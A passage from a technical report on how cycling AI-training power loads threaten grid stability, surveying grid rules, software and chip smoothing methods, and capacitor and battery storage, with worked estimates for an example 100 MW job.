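Krajacic and colleagues looked for the point at which a cycling load would make a stable grid fail. Their smallest test system had four buses, one of which supplied 1,500 MW of load, including a data center that averaged 150 MW. The data center's load cycled at the natural frequency of the critical mode. With a weak grid connection, the system tolerated a swing of 140 MW but became unstable at 160 MW, even though the mode had a damping ratio of nearly 25%. Stronger connections kept the oscillation bounded. The 160 MW swing exceeded the data center's average load, so it was proportionally much larger than the example job's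 swing.

When the researchers cut the generator's damping to a tenth of its original value, the weak system failed at a swing of about 82 MW. The limit rose to about 149 MW when the swings repeated at 10% below the natural frequency, and to about 273 MW at 10% above it.

The second system had two regions joined by a weak link, with a mode at 0.62 Hz. As the swing grew from 50 to 150 MW, the most harmful swing frequency fell from 0.62 to 0.57 Hz, so the oscillator formula is only approximate for large swings. Loads with cycles of about five and eight seconds also excited the mode, through components at three and five times their frequency, respectively.

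The third system had 14 generators in five regions. At its three most sensitive locations, the largest swings the grid could sustain were 124, 322 and 434 MW. When two data centers in one region cycled in step, the voltage oscillation was nearly twice what one site caused alone. When their cycles were half a period apart, the oscillations almost canceled, leaving about 3% of what one site caused.

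That cancellation would be hard to rely on. If two jobs near 0.57 Hz differed in frequency by 1%, they would drift from opposite timing to full alignment in about a minute and a half. Keeping their timing opposite would require the sites to coordinate continuously, and the sites might belong to different companies.

Most of these studies use load models that nobody has checked against a real facility. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* found that almost all simulation studies of workload-driven oscillation and resonance used load profiles that were artificial or derived from records of computing activity. How a grid responds to a cycling load is better understood. Krajacic and colleagues note that particle accelerators, arc furnaces and smelters caused similar problems decades ago. The largest uncertainties for a particular site are therefore likely to be the shape of its load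 and the damping of the nearby grid.

### Disturbances with other causes

Some oscillations near data centers come from power equipment rather than the computing workload. In the Dominion system, an oscillation at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz began in an area with many data centers and lasted about two hours. Synchrophasor records showed that a mode at 10 to 11 Hz gradually lost damping until it became a sustained oscillation, and the facility's owner confirmed that the input stage of its UPS units caused it. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* lists a voltage dip that recurred once a second as the external excitation, but the equipment's control behavior sustained the oscillation.

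Meta found a related problem in one of its facilities in 2017. Server power supplies interacted with the building's electrical network and produced components at 49 and 71 Hz, 11 Hz below and above the grid's 60 Hz, as expected from a power oscillation at about 11 Hz.

The remedy depends on the oscillation's cause. In Dominion's 0.40 Hz case, the facility's workload set the frequency, so changing the job would shift the oscillation to another frequency or remove it. An oscillation caused by the UPS controls requires a change to the controls or the network, whatever the servers are running.

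Data centers also disturb the grid by disconnecting from it after voltage faults. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia caused repeated voltage dips as automatic equipment tried to restore the line. About 1,500 MW of data center load moved to backup power and stayed off the grid for hours. Many facilities count voltage dips and switch to backup after a set number, so several short dips can disconnect more load than one deep dip.

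A larger event occurred on July 22, 2026, when a single fault, which the grid's protection cleared correctly, led about 3,800 MW of load to switch to backup supplies. As the first sites left the grid, its voltage rose, which led others to leave too. Because generation then exceeded the remaining load, grid frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. It was the largest event of its kind in the history of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026).

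These losses began with faults on the grid, not with training swings. In the 2026 case, the loss was more than a hundred times the example job's swing. Each loss was a one-way change that depended on the settings of protective equipment, so a facility that smoothed its training load perfectly could still disconnect during a fault.

Standard models have predicted such behavior poorly. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* compares simulations with measurements from two real voltage dips at data centers. The simulated current differed from the measured current by 112% for the deep dip and 22% for the shallow one. Fitting the model separately to each event reduced the errors to 9% and 6.6%, but the researchers did not test the fitted versions on a new event.

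### NERC's alerts and standards

In a July 2025 white paper, NERC described large loads as sources of "periodic, repetitive, and sustained" forced oscillations, as quoted in the resonance criterion. It also acknowledged that the risks were not always well defined. In an alert that September, NERC called validated dynamic models critical for assessing large loads and asked utilities about their modeling and study practices.

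NERC's May 2026 alert was Level 3, the highest of its three levels, and contains what NERC calls essential actions for utilities and grid operators. In April, when the alert was still a draft, NERC (2026) explained that it would apply while NERC developed binding standards and changed its rules on which companies must register. Most data center owners were not registered with NERC, so NERC could not impose requirements on them directly.

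To address oscillation, the alert directs planners to identify vulnerable areas and grid operators to issue instructions to large computing loads. The resonance criterion paper notes that no numerical test supports either duty, and proposes a formula for one. The alert also sets a model type called PERC1 as the minimum standard for computer models. PERC1 represents how a load disconnects after a voltage fault and later returns, so it is more relevant to the events in Northern Virginia than to the cycle of a training job. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* found no published study that had fitted PERC1 to a measured data center event.

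NERC's guideline *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) also has a section on mitigating oscillations. Utilities can choose whether to follow NERC guidelines, but its reliability standards become enforceable in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

In July 2026, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file one or more standards for computing loads, along with revised registration rules, by December 31. It also asked for a plan by March 1, 2027. According to *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG* (Meier, 2026), that plan will cover next steps toward additional standards.

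NERC (2026) opened a 30-day comment period on five draft standards, which ended on September 18:

- CLO-001-1, on interconnection, studies and modeling data
- CLO-002-1, on operational data and communications
- CLO-003-1, on protection coordination and disturbance monitoring
- FAC-001-5, on facility interconnection requirements
- FAC-002-5, on facility interconnection studies

The standards passed their final ballot in October. In their October form, they would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). A facility running only the example job would meet the 50 MW threshold.

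NERC's board adopted the first standards on October 26. In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The NERC standards were not yet enforceable when that report came out on December 2.

None of the five titles mentions oscillations or ramps, and the titles alone do not establish a national cap on power swings. A utility could still set a limit at a particular site after a required pre-connection study, and better disturbance records would make that limit easier to check. The numerical limits described below come from individual transmission companies.

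### Rules in other countries

Ontario's grid operator, IESO, treats training swings as a separate problem from faults. Its *Technical Requirements for Large Computational Loads Connecting to the Ontario Power System* (2026) lists very fast ramps, periodic oscillations and frequent large fluctuations among the concerns. The May version applied to existing and future computing loads of any size on the transmission system and to those above 10 MW on local distribution networks. By September, the requirements had separate sections for periodic oscillation, load fluctuation and load ramping.

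Ireland's regulator approved a new rule on grid faults on September 22, 2026, and it took effect five weeks later. A large customer must stay connected even if the voltage falls to zero for 0.15 seconds, and must restore at least 90% of its load within half a second after the voltage recovers. Reductions after faults had reached 52% of the country's connected data center load.

A quick recovery after a fault is a steep ramp. If the example job's load fell to zero during a fault and returned to 90 MW in half a second, it would rise at 180 MW per second. A rule that limits ramps in ordinary operation therefore needs an exception for fault recovery. Ontario's May draft required full recovery within one second by default and set no ramp limit on it.

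### Southern Company's limits

A growing number of grid companies have their own rules for large loads. ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements* lists documents from 13 organizations in seven countries. In another publication, ESIG (2026) treats ramp rates, variability and cycling as a separate category of requirement.

Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, has set some of the most specific limits on cycling. Its May 2026 requirements cap fluctuations in a facility's active power, measured where it connects to the grid, at 10 MW for frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz and 2.5 MW for higher frequencies up to 55 Hz. The limits apply separately to each frequency band 0.1 Hz wide.

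In *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective*, Fuller (2026), an engineer at the company, connects the two ranges to different hazards. The lower range contains the frequencies at which generators swing against each other, and the upper range contains the natural frequencies of turbine shafts. In June 2026, the company had contracts for 10 GW of large loads and was in late-stage negotiation for another 10 GW.

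*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* summarizes the limits but doesn't define how to measure a fluctuation's size. The megawatt figures could refer to its amplitude, its peak-to-trough size or its root mean square (RMS), which for a sine wave is the amplitude divided by √2. The table below compares the example job with the limits under all three definitions, assuming that each change between high and low power takes 50 milliseconds.

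| Frequency | Amplitude | Peak to trough | RMS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 17.0 MW | 33.9 MW | 12.0 MW | 10 MW |
| 2 Hz | 7.6 MW | 15.2 MW | 5.4 MW | 10 MW |
| 4 Hz | 4.2 MW | 8.5 MW | 3.0 MW | 10 MW |
| 7 Hz | 2.2 MW | 4.4 MW | 1.5 MW | 2.5 MW |
| 10 Hz | 1.2 MW | 2.4 MW | 0.9 MW | 2.5 MW |

The job exceeds the limit at 1 Hz under every definition. At 2 and 7 Hz it exceeds it only if the limit applies from peak to trough. Its 5 Hz component has an amplitude of 2.4 MW and falls on the boundary between the two ranges, so the result there could also depend on which range's limit applies.

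The upper range is harder to assess from a simple square wave, because a real job also fluctuates within its computing phase and an amplitude of 2.5 MW at a single frequency is only 2.5% of the example job's full draw. Checking the whole range takes more than 110 readings a second. Ordinary synchrophasors are too slow for that, so the utility needs waveform recordings.

How engineers calculate the bins can also change the result. Bins 0.1 Hz wide correspond to a ten-second record. If the cadence were 1.05 Hz, halfway between two bins, a plain Fourier transform would show about 64% of the amplitude in each. The measured amplitude would be 10.8 MW, still over the limit, but its RMS value of 7.6 MW would pass. A longer record or a suitable correction would avoid this.

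A single drop in load can also show up in the transform. If the example job's load fell by 80 MW at a checkpoint, halfway through a ten-second record, the transform would show an amplitude of 51 MW at 0.1 Hz. Fuller describes the hazard as periodic fluctuation, so an analyst would have to decide whether to count an isolated drop.

American Transmission Company (ATC), which operates in the upper Midwest, sets a simpler limit. According to ESIG's *Large Loads* (2025), facilities above 200 MW must vary by less than 25 MW over any five-second period, although a company can use studies to justify an exception. The example job is too small for this rule to apply, but its 30 MW swing would exceed the limit every second.

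The two rules can give different results for the same facility. A facility above ATC's size threshold whose only fluctuation was a 24 MW swing, with the example job's timing, would pass ATC's test. The swing's 1 Hz component would have an amplitude of 13.6 MW, so the facility would fail Southern Company's limit if that limit refers to amplitude. ATC's rule covers ramps and isolated drops and doesn't require choosing a record length, but it makes no distinction between a harmless frequency and one that matches a mode.

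To meet Southern Company's limit at 1 Hz, the example job's swing would have to fall from 30 MW to about 18 MW if the limit refers to amplitude, 9 MW if peak to trough, or 25 MW if RMS. The limit does not increase with facility size, so a 1 GW job with the same proportions would have to cut its 1 Hz amplitude of 170 MW by 94% under the amplitude definition.

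## Smoothing the swings in software and on the chip

An operator whose training job's power draw swings too much for the grid connection can lower the peaks, raise the troughs, or keep separate jobs from dipping at the same time. Capping each chip's power while it computes lowers the peaks but slows training. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes capping as common practice among operators until they know how a job's power behaves. Most of the newer methods raise the troughs by giving chips extra work while they wait for the all-reduce to finish.

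### The energy cost of a steadier load

Extra work during the low phase leaves the peak where it is, so it can only shrink the swing by using more electricity. If a job computes for a share D of each cycle, and filler work raises its low level from P_low to a floor F, then

extra average power = (1 − D) × (F − P_low)

For the example job and a 90 MW floor, this is 0.35 × 20, or 7 MW.

| Floor | Swing | Amplitude at 1 Hz | Extra average power | Extra energy |
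|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 MW | 30 MW | 17.0 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 80 MW | 20 MW | 11.3 MW | 3.5 MW | 3.9% |
| 90 MW | 10 MW | 5.7 MW | 7.0 MW | 7.8% |
| 100 MW | 0 | 0 | 10.5 MW | 11.7% |

The 65 MW floor has no effect because the job never drops that low. If the chips went idle while communicating, so that the load fell to 20 MW, a 90 MW floor would raise the average load of 72 MW by 24.5 MW, or 34%. Overlapping more communication with computation reduces the power a floor adds, because useful work then fills part of the gap.

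Over a year, 7 MW adds up to about 61 GWh, which would cost $3.7 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. A 1 GW job with the same proportions would waste $37 million, in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate for dummy calculations at a gigawatt site.

### Firefly

Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that runs matrix multiplications as filler work on the same GPUs as a training job and discards the results. They considered running a useful lower-priority job instead, but saving and restoring its state would have delayed the smoothing and slowed the main job.

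Knowing when to start the filler is harder than it sounds. The start of the all-reduce seems like a natural trigger, but a GPU's power drops when several computing kernels (individual programs running on the GPU) come to an end, which need not be the moment when communication begins. Firefly watches the GPU's activity instead:

1. It reads a counter that shows how much work the GPU is running.
2. When activity falls below a preset level, it starts enough matrix multiplications to fill the gap.
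3. It pauses the filler at short intervals and reads the counter again, because the counter cannot separate the filler's activity from the training job's.
4. If the training job has become active again, the filler stays off.

The readings have to be fast. NVIDIA's GPUs can supply them every 1 to 100 milliseconds, though less frequent readings are more reliable. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the example job would still drop to 70 MW for a tenth of a second in every iteration, leaving an amplitude of 5.9 MW at 1 Hz. Firefly processes readings every millisecond, which takes up many CPU cores and much of the data link between CPU and GPU.

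Firefly could hold power as high as 100% of TDP, and it slowed training by less than 5%. A 5% slowdown would add ten days to a 200-day run. With that slowdown and a 90 MW floor, the example job would use about 13% more energy for the same training.

Reliability is a bigger obstacle at scale. Firefly shares each GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several programs run on one chip at once, but a fault in one can crash the others. Even if the filler crashed only once in a hundred years on each GPU, it would stop a job on 100,000 GPUs nearly three times a day.

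Cloud customers usually control their rented GPUs directly, so the provider cannot run Firefly without the customer's help. Firefly may also need new settings whenever the training job changes.

### Oracle's and Meta's methods

Oracle's cloud division found a way to avoid the repeated pauses. Its program sends the GPU a tiny task and measures how long the task takes to finish, which is longer on a busy GPU because the task has to wait in a queue. Oracle calls this measurement average elapsed time (AET).

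The program compares AET with two thresholds. If AET is below the lower one, the GPU is idle and the program adds filler. If it is between the two, the program leaves the filler as it is. If it is above the upper one, the filler and the training job are competing for the chip, so the program stops the filler at once. Competition shows up as a longer wait, so the program can detect it without stopping the filler.

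A single measurement is noisy, so the program averages a batch. In Oracle's example, each sample combines 100 tasks. A wait of about 20 microseconds indicates competition, so the program abandons any task after 25 microseconds, and a full sample takes at most 2.5 milliseconds. Two samples are enough to detect a change, so the program reacts in about 5 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond gap in each iteration would leave the example job with an amplitude of only 0.3 MW at 1 Hz.

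Oracle says it tested the method on real training jobs with minimal loss of performance, but the power trace it published comes from a synthetic workload. Because AET measures waiting time rather than power, operators still have to check power with slower sensors. The thresholds differ between GPU models and software versions. Each GPU also needs its own high-priority CPU thread. Oracle also relies on MPS, so its filler presumably carries the same risk of spreading faults.

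Meta chose a simpler design and has reported results from production. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW site with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, where the filler runs continuously. Meta rejected a triggered method like Firefly because it would have required large changes to PyTorch and because its power monitoring was too slow to start and stop the filler in time.

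The program sends a constant stream of instructions to the Tensor Cores, the parts of the GPU that multiply matrices. All its data stays in registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units, so it does not compete with training for memory. On its own it can draw nearly 800 W per GPU. It measures how long its own instructions take, and if they slow down past a preset limit, it yields that part of the chip to the training job. Engineers turn the feature on with one setting. It slowed training by less than 3%.

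Ardestani and colleagues report that the filler "completely mitigated" training's power pulses on a cluster spanning a whole data center region. This is the strongest published evidence that filler works at full scale, though it may not cover every frequency. The site's monitoring system reads even critical equipment at most once every three seconds. If the published curve came from that system, it would show that slow pulses had disappeared but could not rule out a remaining 1 Hz cycle.

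The filler also draws less power than a full load. The site's GPUs had a power limit of 1,020 W. If 83,000 of them dropped from that limit to 800 W in every low phase, their combined power would still swing by 18 MW. The actual swing should be smaller, because communication draws power on top of the filler.

### Google's compiler

Google designs both its accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and the compiler that translates programs into instructions for them, so it can plan for power dips before a job runs. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) explains that the compiler looks for patterns linked to power fluctuations, such as the flags that mark synchronization points. The system then balances the activity of the TPU's main computing blocks around those points so that their activity changes less abruptly.

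In Google's test on a realistic workload, power fluctuations fell by nearly 50%, while training slowed by less than 1% and average power rose slightly. Temperature swings at the chip's hottest point also fell from about 20 to 10 °C, which matters because repeated heating and cooling can warp a chip's package and wear out its connections.

Halving the example job's swing would reduce its 1 Hz amplitude to 8.5 MW, below Southern Company's 10 MW limit if that limit refers to amplitude. Firefly and Meta's filler can fill much more of the dip. But Google's method needs no fast sensing and no second program on the chip, so it avoids the delay and the shared faults. In early 2025 it did not yet cover the start and end of a job, though Gan and Ranganathan described covering them as a possible extension.

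### The controls on NVIDIA's GB200

NVIDIA and Microsoft moved the filling into the chip. Microsoft's blog post *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (2025) says the two companies developed the GB200's power-smoothing feature together. The GPU's power controller runs the feature, which lets it respond quickly without using CPU cores. A developer can program the settings from inside the server, and a cloud provider can do so from outside, without the customer's cooperation. NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information* lists the feature for Blackwell-generation GPUs, including the GB200, and newer ones.

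The ramp-up rate limits how fast the chip's power may rise, in watts per second. An operator finds the setting by dividing the site's limit by the number of chips. If the example job's utility allowed 20 MW per minute, each of the 100,000 chips, together with its share of other equipment, could rise by 3.3 W per second. Going from the idle level of 20 MW to 100 MW would then take four minutes.

The ramp-down rate limits how fast power may fall. When a chip's work ends, the chip has to keep burning power to stay within this limit. At the same 20 MW per minute, the example job would take three and a half minutes to fall from 90 to 20 MW after it ended. This would use about 2 MWh more than an immediate drop, which is trivial for something that happens once per run.

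The power floor is the minimum the chip draws while a job is running. NVIDIA's manual for its nvidia-smi management tool defines it as a percentage of the power ceiling of the whole module, including the CPU, so a 50% floor on a 1,000 W module is 500 W. Power can change freely between the floor and the ceiling, and the ramp limits apply only below the floor. A high floor uses more energy but keeps training fast. Without the floor, a chip limited to 3.3 W per second would need 90 seconds to climb the 300 W back to full power after each exchange of gradients, and training would nearly stop.

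The stop delay sets how long the chip stays at the floor without work before it starts to ramp down. It has to be long enough to cover ordinary interruptions. Suppose the example job has a 90 MW floor and pauses for 60 seconds to write a checkpoint. With a 30-second delay, its load would fall to 80 MW over the remaining 30 seconds, then take another 30 seconds to climb back to the floor. A 60-second delay would avoid that slow recovery but use more energy whenever a job had ended.

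Choukse and colleagues tested all four controls on real GB200s, with a floor at 65% of TDP and an artificial workload that switched between two power levels. The recorded power shows the ramp-up, the steady phase, the stop delay and the ramp-down. The controls worked in this test, but the workload's regular square wave is much simpler than the power curve of a real training job.

The circuitry that burns the power also wears out, and NVIDIA's tool shows the percentage of its lifetime that remains. Oracle says it lasts one to two years depending on use and considers the feature impractical in the long term, while Choukse and colleagues call the expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Both have a stake, since Oracle was presenting an alternative and NVIDIA and Microsoft developed the feature. They agree that wear depends on how often the feature runs and how much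 energy it burns, so an operator can work out how long the circuitry will last under a particular job by watching how fast the percentage falls. A loss of two percentage points a month would mean about four years of use.

### What a 90% floor leaves

Choukse and colleagues used Microsoft's power simulator to apply a 90% floor, the highest the GB200 allows, to the waveform they had recorded from real training on H100 servers. Energy use rose by 10.5%. The increase for the example job is smaller, at 7.8%, because its power doesn't drop as far in the low phase. If its low level were about 64 MW instead of 70 MW, the increase would also be 10.5%.

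A 90% floor would cut the example job's swing from 30 to 10 MW and its 1 Hz amplitude from 17 to 5.7 MW if power never exceeded 100 MW. But GPUs briefly exceed their TDP, and the lowest peak limit available on the GB200 is 1.1 times TDP. A chip's power can therefore range from 90 to 110% of TDP, which is a swing of 20 MW for the example job.

*PACER* (2026) attributes these peaks to abrupt changes in GPU activity from one kernel to the next. Merging kernels into longer ones does not solve the problem, because activity also varies within a kernel. During a large matrix multiplication, for instance, the work rarely divides evenly among the chip's processors, so some finish early and power drops near the end. The same multiplication can also produce different peaks depending on which kernel ran before it.

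How much the peaks matter depends on where and how the utility measures power. Choukse and colleagues say the rack's power supplies should normally absorb them, although this depends on the design. The peaks also barely affect whether a job meets a limit at a single low frequency. If the example job reached 110 MW for the first 50 milliseconds of each computing phase, those peaks alone would have an amplitude of about 1 MW at 1 Hz. But if a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW in total, GB200 smoothing alone would not be enough, because the chips' range is twice that.

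Larger jobs would exceed some grid limits even without the peaks, because those limits do not grow with the facility. A 1 GW job with a 90% floor and the example job's timing would have an amplitude of 57 MW at 1 Hz. Reducing that to 10 MW would require a floor of about 98%, well above what the hardware allows. A 250 MW job with the same 90% floor would still swing by 25 MW, which breaks ATC's rule that large facilities must vary by less than 25 MW over five seconds. If Southern Company's limit refers to peak-to-trough size, even the example job would narrowly exceed it, at 11.3 MW.

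For such cases, Choukse and colleagues suggest adding a program like Firefly, which can fill the last 10%, or storage in the rack. They also propose a backup system that monitors the facility's power spectrum. If a dangerous frequency appeared, the system would first slow the job slightly and, if that failed, disconnect part of the load. Disconnection would need careful design, since disconnecting the whole example job would cause a 100 MW drop, more than three times the swing it was meant to stop.

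### Later NVIDIA chips

NVIDIA's newer systems smooth short dips in power with capacitors in the power supplies instead of relying on filler in every iteration (*How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, 2025). They use the GPUs for smoothing mainly at the start and end of a job. At the start, a controller gradually raises the GPUs' power cap. At the end, when the running average of power falls, a "power burner" keeps the GPUs' draw constant in case work resumes. If work resumes, the burner switches off immediately. Otherwise, it reduces power at a rate the grid can follow.

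This saves most of the energy that a constant floor would waste. Burning 7 MW in every iteration uses 168 MWh a day in the example job, compared with about 2 MWh for one gradual shutdown.

NVIDIA's manual describes settings that make this division possible. A chip can have two power floors, a primary and a secondary. The secondary floor applies while the job is active and can be set low enough that ordinary dips never reach it. When a moving average of power falls close to the secondary floor, the chip switches to the primary floor, which can follow the job's recent average power. If the example job stopped unexpectedly, its chips could hold the load near 89.5 MW before ramping down. While the job was running, the regular 30 MW swing would continue inside the racks, and the capacitors would have to absorb it.

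Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA scheduled to ship in the second half of 2026, links the two parts more closely. Its GPUs continuously monitor the capacitors' charge and adjust their smoothing to match.

### Keeping separate jobs out of step

Operators with several training jobs can reduce the combined swing without burning any energy, by making one job compute while another communicates. Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, do this by delaying the start of new jobs by up to four seconds. For two jobs with the same frequency f and amplitude A, the combined amplitude is

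A_total = √(2A²[1 + cos(φ − 2πfd)])

Here φ is the phase difference between them before the delay, and d is the delay in seconds. Two copies of the example job running exactly in step would have a combined amplitude of 34 MW at 1 Hz. Delaying one copy by a quarter of a second would reduce this to 24 MW, and delaying it by half a second would reduce it to zero. The delay has to be fairly exact, since 0.45 seconds would leave 5.3 MW.

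The researchers simulated a data center that drew about 15 MW on average and ran a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs. Twice a second, their scheduler predicted the total load and chose start times to minimize fluctuations in it between 0.2 and 2 Hz.

| Start times | Mean-square fluctuation, 0.2–2 Hz | Largest swing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As early as possible | 0.79 MW² | 4.7 MW | 0.5 s |
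| Random delay | 0.26 MW² | 3.5 MW | 2.5 s |
| Optimized delay | 0.20 MW² | 3.2 MW | 2.2 s |

Optimized start delays reduced the mean square of the power fluctuations by 74%, which cut their typical size by about half. Random delays reduced the mean square by 67%, so most of the gain came from avoiding simultaneous starts. Jobs that start at unrelated times already have most of this benefit, and optimizing their starts would reduce the typical fluctuation by only another 12%.

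Real jobs would also be harder to time, because they can take minutes to load before they reach their working power. A variation of even half a second in loading time could turn a planned cancellation into full alignment. Zhu and colleagues leave the effect of forecast errors to future work. Slight differences in rhythm between running jobs would also undo the cancellation.

Le Roux Tardif proposes using such differences on purpose to keep a shared power cap from locking jobs together. An operator would give the jobs different iteration rates as well as different starting points, which would slow them slightly. The combined swing would still rise and fall, but the jobs could not easily stay aligned. In the simulations, however, once a disturbance had pushed a varied group of jobs into step, they could stay in step even under conditions where they would not have locked by themselves. Le Roux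 Tardif therefore recommends monitoring the jobs' alignment after every disturbance, using each job's own power readings.

None of this helps when one job dominates the site, because an operator can stagger power across the job's chips only while the job starts up or shuts down.

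## Smoothing the swings with capacitors and batteries

Energy storage can flatten a training job's load without wasting energy on filler work. It charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they compute, so the grid supplies nearly constant power, close to the job's average draw. Storage can also make the job's starts and stops more gradual, but that takes thousands of times more energy.

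### Sizing storage for a cycle and for a ramp

To hold the example job at its 89.5 MW average, storage has to supply 6.8 MJ (1.9 kWh) during each computing phase, as noted earlier. While the chips communicate, they draw 19.5 MW less than the average for 0.35 seconds, which puts the same energy back. For any square wave,

energy per cycle = D(1 − D)ΔP ÷ f

where D is the share of the cycle spent computing, ΔP is the swing and f is the cadence. Slow cycles need more storage than fast ones. With the 6.2-second iterations estimated for Meta's run, the example job would need 42 MJ. If its chips went idle while communicating, the 80 MW swing would need 18 MJ even at 1 Hz.

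An average of 6.8 MW flows into and out of the storage. If the storage returned 90% of what it took in, it would waste about 0.7 MW, compared with 10.5 MW for filler work that held the load at a constant 100 MW.

Now suppose the job stops and its load falls by 80 MW, but the utility allows a ramp of only 10 MW per minute. Storage has to absorb the difference for eight minutes. The energy is

energy per ramp = ΔP² ÷ (2R)

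where R is the ramp limit. This comes to 5.3 MWh, about 2,800 times the energy of one cycle. A sudden start needs the same amount in the other direction, so a battery that had to be ready for either would hold nearly 11 MWh and stay about half charged. The requirement also grows with the square of the drop. A 1 GW job with the same proportions would need ten times as much storage for its cycle, but a hundred times as much (533 MWh) to meet the same ramp limit.

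Capacitors suit the cycle because they can charge and discharge within milliseconds, millions of times, with little wear, but they hold too little energy for their size to cover the ramp. Batteries hold far more but wear out with use. The example job's cycle would pass about 164 MWh a day through its storage, which is 15 full cycles a day for an 11 MWh battery and 0.8 for a 200 MWh battery. Lithium-ion batteries typically last several thousand full cycles, so the smaller battery would reach that limit in about a year, although shallow cycles usually do less damage than deep ones.

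Mughees and colleagues note that most new installations use lithium iron phosphate batteries because they are safe and last for many cycles. Lithium titanate also lasts for many cycles, but it costs too much per kilowatt-hour.

### Why a late response can make a swing worse

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) gives lithium-ion storage a response time of about 100 milliseconds. If a battery matched the job's fluctuations perfectly but d seconds late, a component at frequency f would shrink or grow to

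2 × |sin(πfd)|

times its original size. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, 62% of the example job's 1 Hz component would remain, or 10.5 MW. That is still above Southern Company's 10 MW limit if the limit refers to amplitude. The 2 Hz component would grow from 7.7 to 9.1 MW, because any delay longer than a sixth of a cycle adds to the fluctuation.

A controller can partly avoid this because training repeats. In *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor*, Ko, Zhu and Shim (2025) simulated a battery and a supercapacitor (a capacitor that stores unusually large amounts of energy) under repetitive control, which uses errors from past cycles to correct the next one. This method works best when the cycles are regular.

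### Capacitors in the power supply

The smoothing capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack take up about half the volume of the power supplies, which NVIDIA developed with the manufacturer LITEON. According to NVIDIA, the capacitors store 65 J per GPU. Smoothing the example job's swing at 1 Hz requires 68 J per chip, so the capacitors could absorb nearly all of it if all 65 J were usable.

The capacitors may not be able to release all their stored energy in practice. A capacitor's voltage falls as it discharges, and its stored energy is proportional to the square of its voltage, so one that could fall only to half its starting voltage would release three quarters of its energy. If that limit applied here, the capacitors would leave a swing of about 9 MW. Smoothing iterations of 6.2 seconds would require 423 J per chip, and 65 J would cover only 15% of that.

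NVIDIA's engineers tested the design by putting instruments on a power shelf in a GB200 rack and comparing the old and new supplies. While the rack trained a Megatron language model, the new supplies cut its peak draw from the grid by 30% and largely eliminated the fluctuations, though NVIDIA doesn't report how much fluctuation remained at each frequency. Storage cannot bring the peak below the average, so the test load must have averaged at most 70% of its original peak. For the same reason, the equipment could cut the example job's peak by at most 10.5%.

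Even the smaller cut would let the operator size the site's electrical equipment for 89.5 MW instead of 100 MW, or add about 12% more chips within the same power limit.

NVIDIA's next power systems store a similar amount of energy. Huntington and Tu's *800 VDC Architecture* describes a separate "power rack" that supplies neighboring computing racks with 800-volt direct current. Each of its 18.3 kW power supplies stores 1,200 J, so enough of them to deliver 100 MW would hold 6.6 MJ. The power rack can also contain backup batteries that deliver 80 kW for 60 seconds. Enough of these to deliver 100 MW would hold about 1.7 MWh, less than a third of what is needed when the example job stops. The paper recommends minimizing storage near the racks and adding any more at the facility or grid interface.

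### Storage in the rack, the row or the site

A rack can also have a separate storage unit. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues built one at Stanford that detects changes in load and compensates for them automatically (*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, 2026). In the laboratory, it powered a training load and kept the grid-side ramp within a preset range without software changes. The prototype delivers up to 10 kW, and its parts cost $3,500. At that price, parts for a 100 MW load would cost $35 million, as much as the electricity a 100 MW floor would waste in about six years at $60 per megawatt-hour. Mass production would presumably lower the cost.

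Choukse and colleagues compared possible locations for storage and favored the rack. Storage farther upstream leaves the UPS and distribution equipment exposed to the swings. Because the servers in a synchronous job all peak together, upstream storage also loses its usual advantage, which is that servers with different peaks can share it. Racks already convert alternating to direct current, which makes storage easy to connect. If one rack's storage failed, the effect on the site would be small. In the example job, which has about 1,400 racks, the failure would bring back a swing of only about 21 kW.

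Reducing energy losses is a weaker reason to put storage close to the chips than reducing stress on the equipment and freeing up capacity. Resistive losses rise with the square of the current, but carrying the example job's swing through the building increases them by only 2.6% compared with a steady load of the same average. Mughees and colleagues point out that rack storage can also fail in new ways inside the rack, and that operators pay for every unit while the grid receives part of the benefit.

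| Location | Equipment spared the swing | Losses | Wear | Cost or space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Everything upstream of the supply | Low, since storage connects to direct current | Low with capacitors | Half the supply's volume in the GB300 |
| Rack | Everything upstream of the rack | One added converter | Depends on capacitors or batteries | $350 per kW in parts for the Stanford prototype |
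| Row | Equipment upstream of the row | Low if the row uses direct current | Depends on capacitors or batteries | Fewer, larger units; each failure affects more racks |
| Site | The grid connection | An inverter and usually a transformer, both ways | About 0.8 full cycles a day for 200 MWh in the example job | $38–80 million per 100 MW for two hours |

Sharing a battery or capacitor bank across a row may become more practical as direct-current distribution spreads. Huntington and Tu describe power centers of up to 2 MW at the end of a row, with the first installations expected in the third quarter of 2027. The shared storage could connect to the direct-current link.

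### Site batteries and the xAI campuses

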